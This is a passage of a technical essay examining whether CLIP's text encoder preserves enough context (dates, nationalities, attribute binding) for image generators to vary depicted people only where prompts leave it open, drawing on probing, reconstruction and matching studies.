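# Can CLIP-Style Text Encoders Support Context-Dependent Diversity in Image Generators?

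## How a prompt steers an image generator, and the claim about CLIP

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1, is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A separate network, the text encoder, first converts the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), and the part of the system that makes the picture receives the prompt only in that form. The best-known text encoder belongs to CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, trained to give matching captions and pictures similar vectors.

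CLIP often loses track of which adjective belongs to which noun. This matters for a generator meant to show a variety of people, which should do so for "a doctor" but not for a named king, depending on context in the prompt such as a year, a nationality or a name. If CLIP cannot keep "red" attached to "cube", perhaps it cannot convey that context either, and a generator built on it can learn only to vary everyone or no one. Whether this follows depends on how the generator turns a prompt, such as "a soldier in 1943", into a picture.

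### From the prompt to vectors

A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens, pieces of text that each have an entry in a fixed vocabulary. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 entries, according to the paper that introduced it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Common words usually have their own token, but numbers are usually split into digits. In a worked example from the *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, a reimplementation of OpenAI's tokeniser, "abc123" becomes "abc 1 2 3". The year in the example prompt, 1943, therefore reaches the encoder as four tokens, 1, 9, 4 and 3, and the encoder's layers must combine them to represent it as a date. A marker at each end brings the prompt to nine tokens, and padding extends it to the standard length of 77.

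Each token then becomes a vector, and a stack of transformer layers (twelve in the base model) repeatedly updates every vector with information from the others. In CLIP, as *Magnet* (2024) points out, a mask keeps each word from drawing on anything to its right. The vector at "soldier" is the same in "a soldier in 1943" as in "a soldier in 2020", because the year comes later. The year can affect only the vectors at its own digits, at the end marker and at the padding after it. In the prompt "in 1943, a soldier", the vector at "soldier" could also carry information about the year.

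The encoder's output comes in two forms, and much of the argument about CLIP turns on which of them a generator reads. The token states are the whole sequence of vectors, one per token. The pooled embedding is a single vector that summarises the prompt. CLIP computes it from the last-layer vector at the end marker, the one place among the prompt's own tokens that is sure to have every word to its left. In the notation of *TuneVLSeg* (2024), slightly simplified,

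$$z = P^{\top} h_{\text{end}},$$

where $h_{\text{end}}$ is that last-layer vector and $P$ is a learned matrix that maps it into the space CLIP's text and image vectors share.

### What CLIP's training rewards

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. The task was matching. Each training step took a batch of $N$ = 32,768 pairs, and the two encoders had to produce vectors from which one could tell which caption went with which picture. Write $u_i$ for the vector of picture $i$ and $v_j$ for the pooled embedding of caption $j$, both scaled to length one, so that $u_i \cdot v_j$ measures their similarity. The loss is

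$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of matching picture $i$ to its own caption out of all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of matching caption $i$ to its own picture. Training raises both. The number $\alpha$, which the model also learns, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

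The pooled embedding is the only text vector in the formula. *Magnet* points out that CLIP's training gives no word-level supervision, although generators use the vectors at the words. Those vectors affect the loss only by feeding into the end marker.

The loss also rewards the encoder only for keeping information that helps to pick one picture out of 32,768. Word order will seldom help, since a batch that contains "a red cube and a blue sphere" is unlikely to contain "a blue cube and a red sphere" too. A year might well help, because photographs from 1943 tend to look different from recent ones. This suggests that CLIP represents dates fairly well and which adjective goes with which noun poorly, though measurements could show otherwise. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) similarly describes an encoder "optimised for visual alignment rather than fine-grained linguistic structure".

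### From vectors to the picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. They start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps until a picture is left. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder first compresses pictures into a smaller grid of numbers, and the denoising takes place on that grid. During training the developers add a known amount of noise $\epsilon$ to a compressed picture, and the network has to predict the noise from the result:

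$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right].$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $y$ is the prompt, and $\tau(y)$ is the set of vectors from the text encoder, through which alone the prompt affects the network. After training, each run begins with fresh noise, so the same prompt yields a different soldier each time. The network has learned a distribution over pictures given the prompt, $p(x \mid y)$, and diversity is a property of that distribution.

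The vectors get into the picture through cross-attention, a set of layers inside the image network (in Stable Diffusion a U-Net, the older of the two main designs):

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The queries $Q$ come from the picture, one for each location on the grid. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the token states, one of each per token, and $d$ is the length of a query. At every location, the layer compares the query with all 77 keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A location where a tunic is forming can thus put a lot of weight on both "soldier" and the digits of the year, while a location in the sky puts its weight on other tokens. This happens in many layers and at every denoising step, so the image network has many chances to combine "soldier" with "1943"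 itself, even though CLIP's vector at "soldier" contains no information about the date.

Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the image network. Stable Diffusion instead uses a fixed, pretrained CLIP encoder and passes its non-pooled output to the U-Net, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. Training the generator therefore could not make up for what CLIP's own training had left out.

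Later models use different combinations of vectors. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists the inputs of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and of its larger successor, SDXL. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) gives those of Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). Black Forest Labs has released no official technical description of its model FLUX.1, but Greenberg (2025) worked out the design from the source code in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*. In the table, OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and T5 is a Google language model trained only on text.

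| Generator | Token states from | Pooled embedding from | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | none | U-Net |
| SDXL | CLIP and OpenCLIP, joined | OpenCLIP | U-Net |
| SD3 | CLIP and OpenCLIP (77 states), T5 (77 states) | CLIP and OpenCLIP | diffusion transformer |
| FLUX.1 | T5 (up to 512 states) | CLIP | diffusion transformer |

The diffusion transformer, the newer design, puts text and picture tokens into one sequence and lets each attend to the other, so the text vectors keep changing as the picture forms. In FLUX.1, as *SHIFT* (2026) explains, the model also combines the pooled embedding with the signal for the current denoising step and uses the result to rescale and gate the computation inside each block. This adjustment is global, so it may be able to shift a whole picture towards the 1940s, but it is poorly suited to making one of two people French and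 the other Japanese. Esser and colleagues supplied the token states as well because they took the pooled embedding to hold only coarse-grained information.

A claim about CLIP therefore matters much more for some generators than for others. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, everything in the prompt has to pass through a CLIP-style encoder. In FLUX.1, CLIP contributes one vector, and the year in the prompt can also reach the generator through T5. Some recent models don't use CLIP. FLUX.2 uses a large language model as its encoder (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*), and Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a model trained on both language and images, according to *DiTailed* (2026).

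### Binding, bags of words and diversity

Attribute binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object. For "a red cube and a blue sphere", *CoBind* (2026) requires the attention of "red" to cover the cube and stay off the sphere. *GenEval* (2023) names two kinds of failure: swapping, where the colours change places, and leakage, where a colour ends up on the background. *T2I-CompBench++* (2023) locates the problem in prompts with multiple attributes and multiple objects. "A soldier in 1943" mentions only one person, so the year can't attach to the wrong person.

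A bag of words records which words occur but not their order or grouping. It is identical for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere", so a generator given only this representation would have to guess which shape is which colour. Critics often describe CLIP as behaving like a bag of words. However, a strict bag of words for "a soldier in 1943" still includes the year. A bag of *tokens* would not distinguish 1943 from 1934 or 1349, because all three consist of the same four digits. Spingarn and colleagues make the same distinction with "housework" and "workhouse", which split into the same two tokens. Registering a date therefore requires some sensitivity to order, but much less than matching two colours to two shapes.

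Context-conditional diversity means varying the gender or ethnicity of the people shown only where the prompt leaves it open. Over-diversification means varying these attributes even where the prompt or historical facts determine them. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) presents DivBench, a benchmark built around this distinction, which groups prompts by what determines the attributes. "Farmer" leaves both open. "Actress" determines gender through the meaning of the word, "pope" through the rules of an institution, and "president of the United States" through the historical record. Over-diversification became a public issue in February 2024, when Google suspended image generation in Gemini after it had shown, among other things, racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers.

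The running example falls between these extremes. Soldiers in 1943 served in the Soviet, Indian, Japanese, American and many other armies, and some were women. The year changes the proportions but still leaves many kinds of people possible, and "a German soldier in 1943" narrows the range much further. If $a$ is the gender or ethnicity of the person shown, the distribution $p(a \mid y)$ should depend on the prompt $y$ and be nearly uniform for some prompts and concentrated almost entirely on one value for others.

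### The claim in premises

Set out in steps, the claim about CLIP runs as follows.

1. CLIP's text encoder binds attributes to objects poorly.
2. It therefore does not represent cues such as an era, a nationality or a named person.
3. A generator cannot condition its pictures on information that its text encoder has dropped.
4. A generator trained to diversify the people it shows therefore learns diversity as an unconditional rule, the same for every prompt.

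*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's paper on DALL·E 2, already offered the opening premise as a hypothesis, that "the CLIP embedding itself does not explicitly bind attributes to objects". That embedding is a single vector, so the hypothesis may not apply to the token states that Stable Diffusion uses. CompVis lists "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" among the prompts that Stable Diffusion handles badly, but doesn't say which part of the system causes the problem.

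The closest published statement of the broader conclusion comes from Friedrich and colleagues. They use a large language model to decide, for each prompt, which attributes a generator should vary, and they justify the extra step as compensation for "the limited contextual awareness of text encoders like CLIP". They make this remark in passing and don't examine an encoder or discuss binding, so the four-step argument above is a reconstruction that goes further than they do. But it is a natural way to fill in the reasoning, and if it were right, their remedy would be nearly unavoidable for any generator that depends on CLIP.

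Premise 3 needs no experiment. If two prompts produce identical vectors, an image network that receives only those vectors must produce the same range of pictures for both. But "dropped" has to mean missing from every vector the generator reads, including the T5 vectors in SD3 and FLUX.1.

Researchers can test Premise 1 by comparing the vectors for prompts that differ only in which colour goes with which shape. Premise 2 combines a factual statement with an inference. Researchers can test the statement by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen vectors to recover, say, the decade, or by changing the year in a prompt and seeing whether the picture changes. The inference looks doubtful even without a test, because an encoder could mix up the colours of cubes and spheres and still encode that a prompt mentions 1943.

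Premise 4 is a prediction about training, and it could come true for reasons unrelated to CLIP. Suppose the encoder preserved the year perfectly, but the diversity training rewarded variation in every picture and included no cases where variation should stop. The generator would have no examples from which to learn an exception, and its output would match the prediction. To attribute the failure to the encoder, one would have to train the generator on cases where variation should stop and find that it still didn't learn the exception.

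## What an encoder must preserve for diversity to depend on context

$E(y)$ denotes everything the text encoders pass to the generator about a prompt $y$, so the generator samples an image from $p(x \mid E(y))$. Two prompts with the same encoding therefore give the same distribution over images, however the image network is trained, so premise 3 of the claim about CLIP holds by definition.

Suppose a generator is trained on such a pair of prompts, both equally common, and women make up 50% of the people in the training pictures for the first and 2% for the second. If the generator fits these data as well as it can, it will show women 26% of the time for both, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. A stronger reward for diversity raises both figures together. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) used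 the same reasoning to look for faults. They reasoned that if two inputs with different meanings produce the same output, at least one of the outputs must be wrong.

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, covers encodings that keep some of the context and lose the rest. Let $C$ be a fact about the prompt, such as whether it leaves gender open, and let the mutual information $I(C;X)$ measure, in bits, how much the picture $X$ reveals about $C$. Because the picture depends on the prompt only through the encoding,

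$$I(C;X) \le I(C;E(Y)) \le I(C;Y).$$

If half of all prompts leave gender open, $C$ contains one bit of information. If the encoder preserves only a tenth of that bit, a picture can carry at most a tenth of a bit about $C$, and the same limit applies to a thousand pictures from one prompt taken together. The inequality gives only an upper limit, because an image network can still fail to use a cue that the encoder preserves perfectly.

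Exact collisions between encodings are probably very rare. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a language model of the usual left-to-right design almost surely gives different prompts different vectors at the last token. The squared distance between two such vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume, which random initial weights have probability zero of hitting. The proof rules out the first case by giving an example of weights that separate the two prompts. It also shows that gradient descent does not move the weights into the zero-volume set. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models.

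CLIP's text encoder has the same left-to-right design but was trained on a different task. The proof relies mostly on the smoothness of the layers, so it probably carries over, but the study did not test CLIP. Real models also compute with finite precision, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats in its summary of the proof. If a pipeline cuts prompts off at 77 tokens, two prompts that differ only after the cut have the same encoding. Otherwise, the distance between the encodings is what matters.

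### Encodings that are merely close

A very simple learner gives a feel for the numbers. The perceptron sorts vectors into two classes, here "vary the people" and "hold back", by the sign of a weighted sum, and it adjusts its weights when it gets an example wrong. A 1962 result by Novikoff, which *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) proves afresh, limits the number of adjustments to

$$\frac{r^2}{\rho^2},$$

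where $r$ is the length of the longest vector and $\rho$ is the margin, the distance from the best dividing boundary to the nearest vector. For two encodings of length one with cosine similarity $s$ (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles), the best margin is $\sqrt{(1-s)/2}$, so the limit becomes $2/(1-s)$. That is 20 adjustments at a similarity of 0.9, 200 at 0.99 and 2,000 at 0.999. Only at exactly 1 does separation become impossible. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, the limit does not depend on how many numbers each vector has.

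Similar encodings also seem to cause errors in image networks, which are far more complicated than a perceptron. Tong and colleagues collected pairs of captions that CLIP encoded similarly but a text-only model did not. They had GPT-4 describe the patterns in these captions and write new pairs, which they gave to three versions of Stable Diffusion and to Midjourney 5.1. For 80% of the pairs, at least one picture failed to match its prompt, compared with 20% when they skipped the search for similar encodings. The failure rate rose fairly steadily with CLIP similarity and was 65% at a similarity of about 0.88.

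At a similarity of 0.88, however, a perceptron would need at most 16 adjustments to tell one pair apart. Those encodings were far enough apart to distinguish, and training may have done little to make the generators use the difference. The similarity score also compares pooled embeddings, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 does not use. Some of these prompts are evidently hard whatever the encoder, since about 71% still failed when Tong and colleagues tried 27 of them on DeepFloyd, a generator with a T5 encoder.

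Whether a cue is faint also depends on what reads it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for instance all linear ones:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(E \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid E).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C)$ is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in the class can achieve when predicting $C$ without the encoding, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid E)$ is the lowest it can achieve with the encoding. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of it. Decryption makes that information usable without adding any, so it doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. Similarly, the layers of an image network could make a year usable even if a linear rule would miss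 it.

Something similar happens on CLIP's image side. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP's similarity score with language models that read pictures through the same CLIP image encoder, with the same weights. The language models were much more accurate on many visual reasoning tasks, so the encoder had kept details that the similarity score didn't reflect. This doesn't establish that CLIP's text encoder keeps as much, but it is a good reason not to treat a high similarity between two prompts as proof of lost information.

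Training may also lead a model to rely on an easier cue instead of a faint one. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained a small network on artificial data with an easy feature and a harder one that predicted the answer better. The network favored the easy feature even when its predictivity was 0.8 and the harder feature's was 0.9. A generator might likewise learn to limit diversity for every soldier, because the word "soldier" is easy to detect, and never learn to use the year. Whether training penalizes this shortcut depends on the examples.

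### Presence, assignment and inference

The claim about CLIP treats "representing a cue" as a single ability, but a prompt can require three: presence, assignment and inference. Presence is the least demanding and requires only that the encoding change when the cue is there. Assignment means that the generator can link the cue to the right person. Inference means using the cue to determine who was likely to be there, for example using "soldier" and "1943" to determine the demographic make-up of the armies of the Second World War.

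An encoder that is a perfect bag of words shows how far presence and assignment can come apart. Let it count only four words and ignore the rest:

| Prompt | soldier | tourist | 1943 | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a soldier in 1943 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a soldier today | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a soldier from 1943 beside a tourist from today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a soldier from today beside a tourist from 1943 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

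Suppose the developers want to vary people from today and keep people from 1943 close to the historical record. For the one-person prompts, a linear rule can do this by subtracting the count of "1943" from the count of "today" and diversifying if the result is positive. The score is −1 for "a soldier in 1943" and +1 for "a soldier today". The encoder therefore supports diversity that depends on the year, even though it doesn't preserve which of two shapes is red.

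The two-person prompts have identical vectors, so no rule can separate them. If the generator diversifies the soldier with probability $q$, it is right with probability $1-q$ for the prompt with the 1943 soldier and $q$ for the other. When both prompts are equally common, its average accuracy is one half for any $q$.

The generator could still limit the damage by picking one of the two people at random, drawing that person in 1943 clothes, and holding back diversity for that person only. Half the pictures would then be right. In the other half, the tourist and the soldier would have swapped eras, which is an ordinary binding error, but each person would still fit the era they were drawn in. So even here, losing track of which person belongs to which era doesn't force a generator to diversify everyone or no one.

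*Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) traces the binding problem to an example that Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, described in 1961. In it, a system has one detector each for squares, triangles, things at the top and things at the bottom. When there is only one object, the active detectors identify it completely. When there is a square and a triangle at different heights, all four detectors are active and nothing indicates which shape is on top. Similarly, if the shapes are replaced with the soldier and the tourist, and the positions with the two dates, both ways of pairing people with dates produce the same vector.

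An encoder can support assignment by preserving only the words and their positions. The encodings of the two-person prompts then differ, since "1943" is the fourth word in one and the ninth in the other, and the image network can infer which words belong together. Spingarn and colleagues found that generators built on diffusion transformers do about as well with such a "bag of position-tagged words" as with the full text embeddings. CLIP's encoder also has position information and is not a pure bag of words. The four-word encoder is therefore a worst case, and even it preserves enough information for one-person prompts.

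### Combining cues without binding them

One might object that context rarely depends on a single word. "German", "soldier" and "1943" together narrow the range of people much more than any one of them does alone, so perhaps the encoder has to bind the three into one meaning before a generator can respond to them.

A linear rule over word counts can already handle this case by holding back only when the counts of the three words add up to three. But a linear rule cannot implement every policy. For example, an artificial policy might diversify soldiers today and tourists in 1943, but not soldiers in 1943 or tourists today. The count vectors of the first two prompts add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do those of the other two. Any linear score therefore gives both pairs the same total, and it cannot put both members of one pair above a threshold and both members of the other below it.

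A network with one hidden layer has no such trouble. One hidden unit can respond to "soldier" together with "today", another to "tourist" together with "1943", and the output can diversify if either is active. A theorem by Zaheer and colleagues, which the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) restates, makes the point general. Any function $f$ of a set $S$ of words that ignores their order has the form

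$$f(S) = \rho\left(\sum_{w \in S} \phi(w)\right).$$

The function $\phi$ turns each word into a vector, and $\rho$ is a function, usually nonlinear, of the sum of those vectors. The word-count vector is one such sum, in which $\phi$ gives every word its own coordinate. So a sufficiently flexible network after the encoder can respond to any combination of words present. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable $\rho$ exists, and training may not find it.

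The objection still has some force when the same words can play different roles. "A soldier from Japan in Germany" and "a soldier from Germany in Japan" contain exactly the same words but call for different people, so word order matters even though each prompt mentions only one person. A bag of words is enough for a one-person prompt only when the words themselves make the roles of its cues clear, as in "a German soldier in 1943".

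### Where inference gets its knowledge

The digits "1943" don't indicate who served in which army. Even if an encoder preserved every word, in order and correctly grouped, the generator would still need that knowledge from somewhere. The knowledge can be a statistical association rather than a stated fact. If the training pictures captioned "1943" mostly show certain kinds of soldiers, the weights can store those proportions.

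Some such associations seem to be stored in the text encoder. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) changed one layer of the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 0.24% of the model's parameters, and left the image network unchanged. After one edit, the prompt "The President of the United States" produced Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. On a test set of 100 roles and appearances, 93% of pictures showed the new result after the edit, and 95% of checks on related prompts that should have stayed the same showed no change. The edit moves the vector for the office towards that of the new holder. The image network still has to supply Biden's face, so the knowledge needed for the picture is divided between the text encoder and the image network.

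Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for the location more directly. They added noise to the vector of a prompt's key word so that the picture no longer matched the prompt. Then they restored the original activity one layer at a time to see which layer repaired the picture. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, only the first self-attention layer repaired it, at the last token of the key phrase. In the U-Net, many components contributed, and they differed between objects, style, colour and action. But the same technique failed to pinpoint a location in SDXL and DeepFloyd, according to *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), and *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that knowledge is distributed quite differently across the newer architectures.

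The knowledge can also come from outside the generator. For *WISE*, Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 prompts, such as "Einstein's favorite musical instrument", that mostly don't name what the picture should show. They scored 20 models from 0 to 1, chiefly on whether their images showed the right thing. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to state the answer.

| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
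|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| SDXL (version 0.9) | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.62 | 0.88 |

On the prompts about time, some of which depend on a specific year or century, SDXL's score rose from 0.48 to 0.71. The generator and its CLIP-style encoders were the same in both conditions, so much of the original failure was in working out what the prompt implied. Even Qwen-Image, which takes its text vectors from a much stronger model than CLIP, gained 0.26. *World-To-Image* (2025) extends the approach with an agent that looks up unfamiliar subjects on the web and gives the generator a better prompt or reference pictures, again without changing the generator.

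More recent models show the same pattern. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, rewrote 240 knowledge-dependent prompts as direct visual instructions. The share of pictures that met every requirement rose from 27% to 41%, so most still failed even with the facts supplied. For prompts that relied on recalling an unstated fact, the share doubled from 33% to 67%. Yu and colleagues caution that rewriting also changes which instructions a model has to follow, so the gain can't be attributed to missing knowledge alone.

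## How well CLIP's text encoder binds attributes

The claim about CLIP assumes that its text encoder binds attributes to objects poorly. Most of the evidence comes from matching tests, which give CLIP a picture and two captions and count how often the right caption gets the higher similarity score. CLIP does badly on these tests, but the score also depends on the image encoder and on whether the two encoders represent the same fact in the same way, so poor results don't show where the fault lies. Two groups have studied the text vectors alone, and their results seem to conflict. One could rarely reconstruct a caption about two coloured animals from CLIP's vector, while the other could identify the colour of each object almost without error.

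### Matching pictures to captions

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models match attributes to the right objects in annotated photographs. Each photograph shows two objects, and the wrong caption swaps their attributes, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP picked the right caption in 62% of 28,748 cases, where guessing gives 50%. Two other vision-language models, BLIP and X-VLM, reached 88% and 87%. CLIP does have some sensitivity to word order. When it had to choose the original caption over four scrambled versions, it was right for 46% of pictures in one collection and 59% in another, where guessing gives 20%.

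The 62% score may overstate how well CLIP binds attributes, because a model can reject an implausible caption, such as one describing an open cat, without looking at the picture. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, gave the captions alone to ChatGPT, which picked the right one 80% of the time. Colours on plain shapes largely avoid this problem, because a blue cube is about as plausible as a red one. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, found that CLIP was right 56% of the time for coloured shapes, and 51% and 50% of the time for two sets of coloured animals.

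Newer models of the same kind still have the problem. Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, tested 20 models from the CLIP family and from SigLIP, a related family with a different loss. All had trouble matching colours to objects, although the SigLIP models did better. The models also tended to give high scores to captions that repeat a colour or an object, such as "a red cube and a red sphere" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. A strict bag of words would separate those two descriptions, since only one of them contains "blue". As a description of how CLIP matches, "bag of words" is if anything generous. (The formula for generating the wrong captions seems to let in one that is right, with the two objects in the opposite order, so some of these errors may be harmless.)

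Yuksekgonul and colleagues traced the weakness to training. They shuffled the words of every caption in two standard datasets and tested whether models could still find the matching image. Most models lost only a little accuracy. CLIP's loss rewards this same kind of matching, and its training batches seldom contain two captions that differ only in word order, so CLIP has little need to learn it. The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included captions with swapped words. The resulting model, NegCLIP, improved from 46% to 86% at picking out the unscrambled caption but only from 62% to 71% at assigning attributes, so it seems much easier to teach CLIP to notice scrambled sentences than to teach it which adjective goes with which noun.

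### Rebuilding the caption from one vector

Kamath and colleagues also ran a text-only test. They trained a decoder, the language model T5-large, on about three million web captions to reconstruct each caption from its pooled embedding alone. They then tested it on 18,100 new prompts with randomly paired nouns, such as a crab lifting a rhino, so that it could not rely on guesswork. For ViT-L/14, the larger of the two standard CLIP models in the study, an average of 28.5% of reconstructions matched the prompt exactly.

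A single vector can hold these prompts. When Kamath and colleagues trained an encoder specifically to make captions recoverable, the decoder got 92.9% of them exactly right. So the shortfall comes from what CLIP's encoder puts into its vector or from how well the decoder learned to read it.

The results for each prompt type are more informative than the average. SBERT, in the last column, is a sentence encoder trained only on text. NegCLIP is based on the smaller CLIP model.

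| Prompt (exact match, %) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | NegCLIP | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 33.0 | 2.3 | 54.0 |
| an orange cat | 81.8 | 42.2 | 91.8 |
| a cat and a dog | 48.4 | 52.8 | 56.0 |
| an orange cat and a dog | 30.2 | 41.4 | 41.8 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 23.6 | 35.6 | 32.8 |

Much of the drop from 81.8% to 23.6% must have causes other than failed binding, because "a cat and a dog" has no attributes to bind and still comes out right only 48.4% of the time. "A cat" does worse than "an orange cat" because the decoder tends to embellish short prompts. In one case it turned "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand".

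To isolate binding errors, Kamath and colleagues took the prompts with attributes to assign, kept the cases in which the decoder recovered all the words, and checked their order. For ViT-L/14 the order was wrong 55.5% of the time. With two objects there are usually two ways to pair the words, so this is no better than chance. If the same rate holds for prompts like "an orange cat and a brown dog", the decoder recovered all the words in roughly 53% of cases (23.6 divided by 0.445) and paired them correctly in fewer than half of those. On this rough estimate, missing or altered words account for more of the failures than wrong pairings do.

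SBERT's reconstructions had the wrong order 44.2% of the time, so the problem isn't limited to encoders trained on images. The decoder, T5, may also be partly responsible. Kamath and colleagues point out that biases from its earlier training may lead it to write "a dog chasing a cat" when the vector encodes a cat chasing a dog.

They also compared reconstruction with matching on a set of paired photographs. When the decoder failed on at least one of the two captions, CLIP also failed to choose the right picture in 96% of cases. When the decoder got both captions right, CLIP still failed in 59%. They conclude that CLIP can match a caption properly only if the caption is recoverable from the text vector, but that recoverability is not enough by itself. The correlation is strong, but a failed reconstruction shows only that this decoder did not recover the information.

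### Reading off one attribute at a time

Koishigarina and colleagues set a much easier task. For each kind of object they trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the numbers in a frozen vector for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a}\left(w_{o,a}\cdot z + b_{o,a}\right).$$

Here $z$ is the pooled embedding of a caption such as "blue cylinder and red cube", $o$ is the object being asked about, say the cube, and $a$ ranges over eight colours. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and offsets $b$ but not the encoder. A weighted sum can compute very little, so a successful probe is normally good evidence that the embedding already contains the answer in an accessible form. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the information is usable by linear predictors.

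On combinations of two objects not seen in training, the probes identified the colours of shapes with 100% accuracy, where guessing gives about 12%. They scored 99% and 100% on the two sets of animals. Accuracy stayed above 80% when captions listed as many as ten objects.

However, the baseline is also high. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained a randomly initialised text encoder only to report which colours a caption contains, without linking them to objects. Probes on this encoder, which was meant to act as a bag of words, still named the right colour 85% of the time. CLIP's text encoder scored 100%, so the gap is 15 percentage points. The study instead compares the 85% with 96%, which is CLIP's score for images.

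A strict bag of words could not score anywhere near 85%. In the scenes with coloured shapes, the two objects have the same colour in one case out of eight. In the other seven, word counts leave a choice between two colours. The best accuracy to expect is therefore

$$\frac{1}{8}\cdot 1 + \frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.56.$$

So the control encoder was not really a bag of words. Its training did not reward encoding pairs, but a transformer also receives the position of every word, and the final vector retained enough of that information for the probes to use.

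In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found something similar with an untrained encoder. On a stricter test, where a probe had to rank the objects in the caption above every absent one, an untrained text encoder scored 60% and CLIP scored 100%. The 60% may be an underestimate, because the untrained encoder's score rose to 93% in one control condition where they subtracted mismatched object vectors.

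Much of what the probes find therefore comes from the architecture rather than from what CLIP learned from its captions. This weakens the conclusion that CLIP has learned which colour belongs to which shape. It matters less for whether a generator could recover the pairing, since the information is in the vector either way.

### Why matching misses what a probe finds

If the text vector contains the pairing, the comparison with pictures must be going wrong somewhere. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this by inserting a single matrix $A$ into the similarity score:

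$$s(x,y) = u \cdot A v,$$

where $u$ is the vector of picture $x$ and $v$ is the pooled embedding of caption $y$. Both encoders stayed frozen, and only the matrix learned, from correct captions and swapped ones. On unseen scenes, accuracy rose from 58% to 95% for coloured shapes, and from 53% to 97% and from 50% to 94% for the two sets of animals. By the data-processing inequality, the matrix can't add information that CLIP's text vector lacks, so the pairing must already have been there.

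The gain on real photographs was smaller. The matrix raised accuracy on the attribute test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues from 63% to 69%, slightly less than NegCLIP achieved by retraining the whole model. The matrix also made CLIP worse at naming single objects, lowering its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of this, from 56% to 46%.

Uselis and colleagues offer an account of why the ordinary similarity score misses the pairing. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to a sum of vectors for the objects in it. One can write the vector for a red cube as

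$$u_{\text{red cube}} = c_{\text{red}} + c_{\text{cube}} + r_{\text{red cube}},$$

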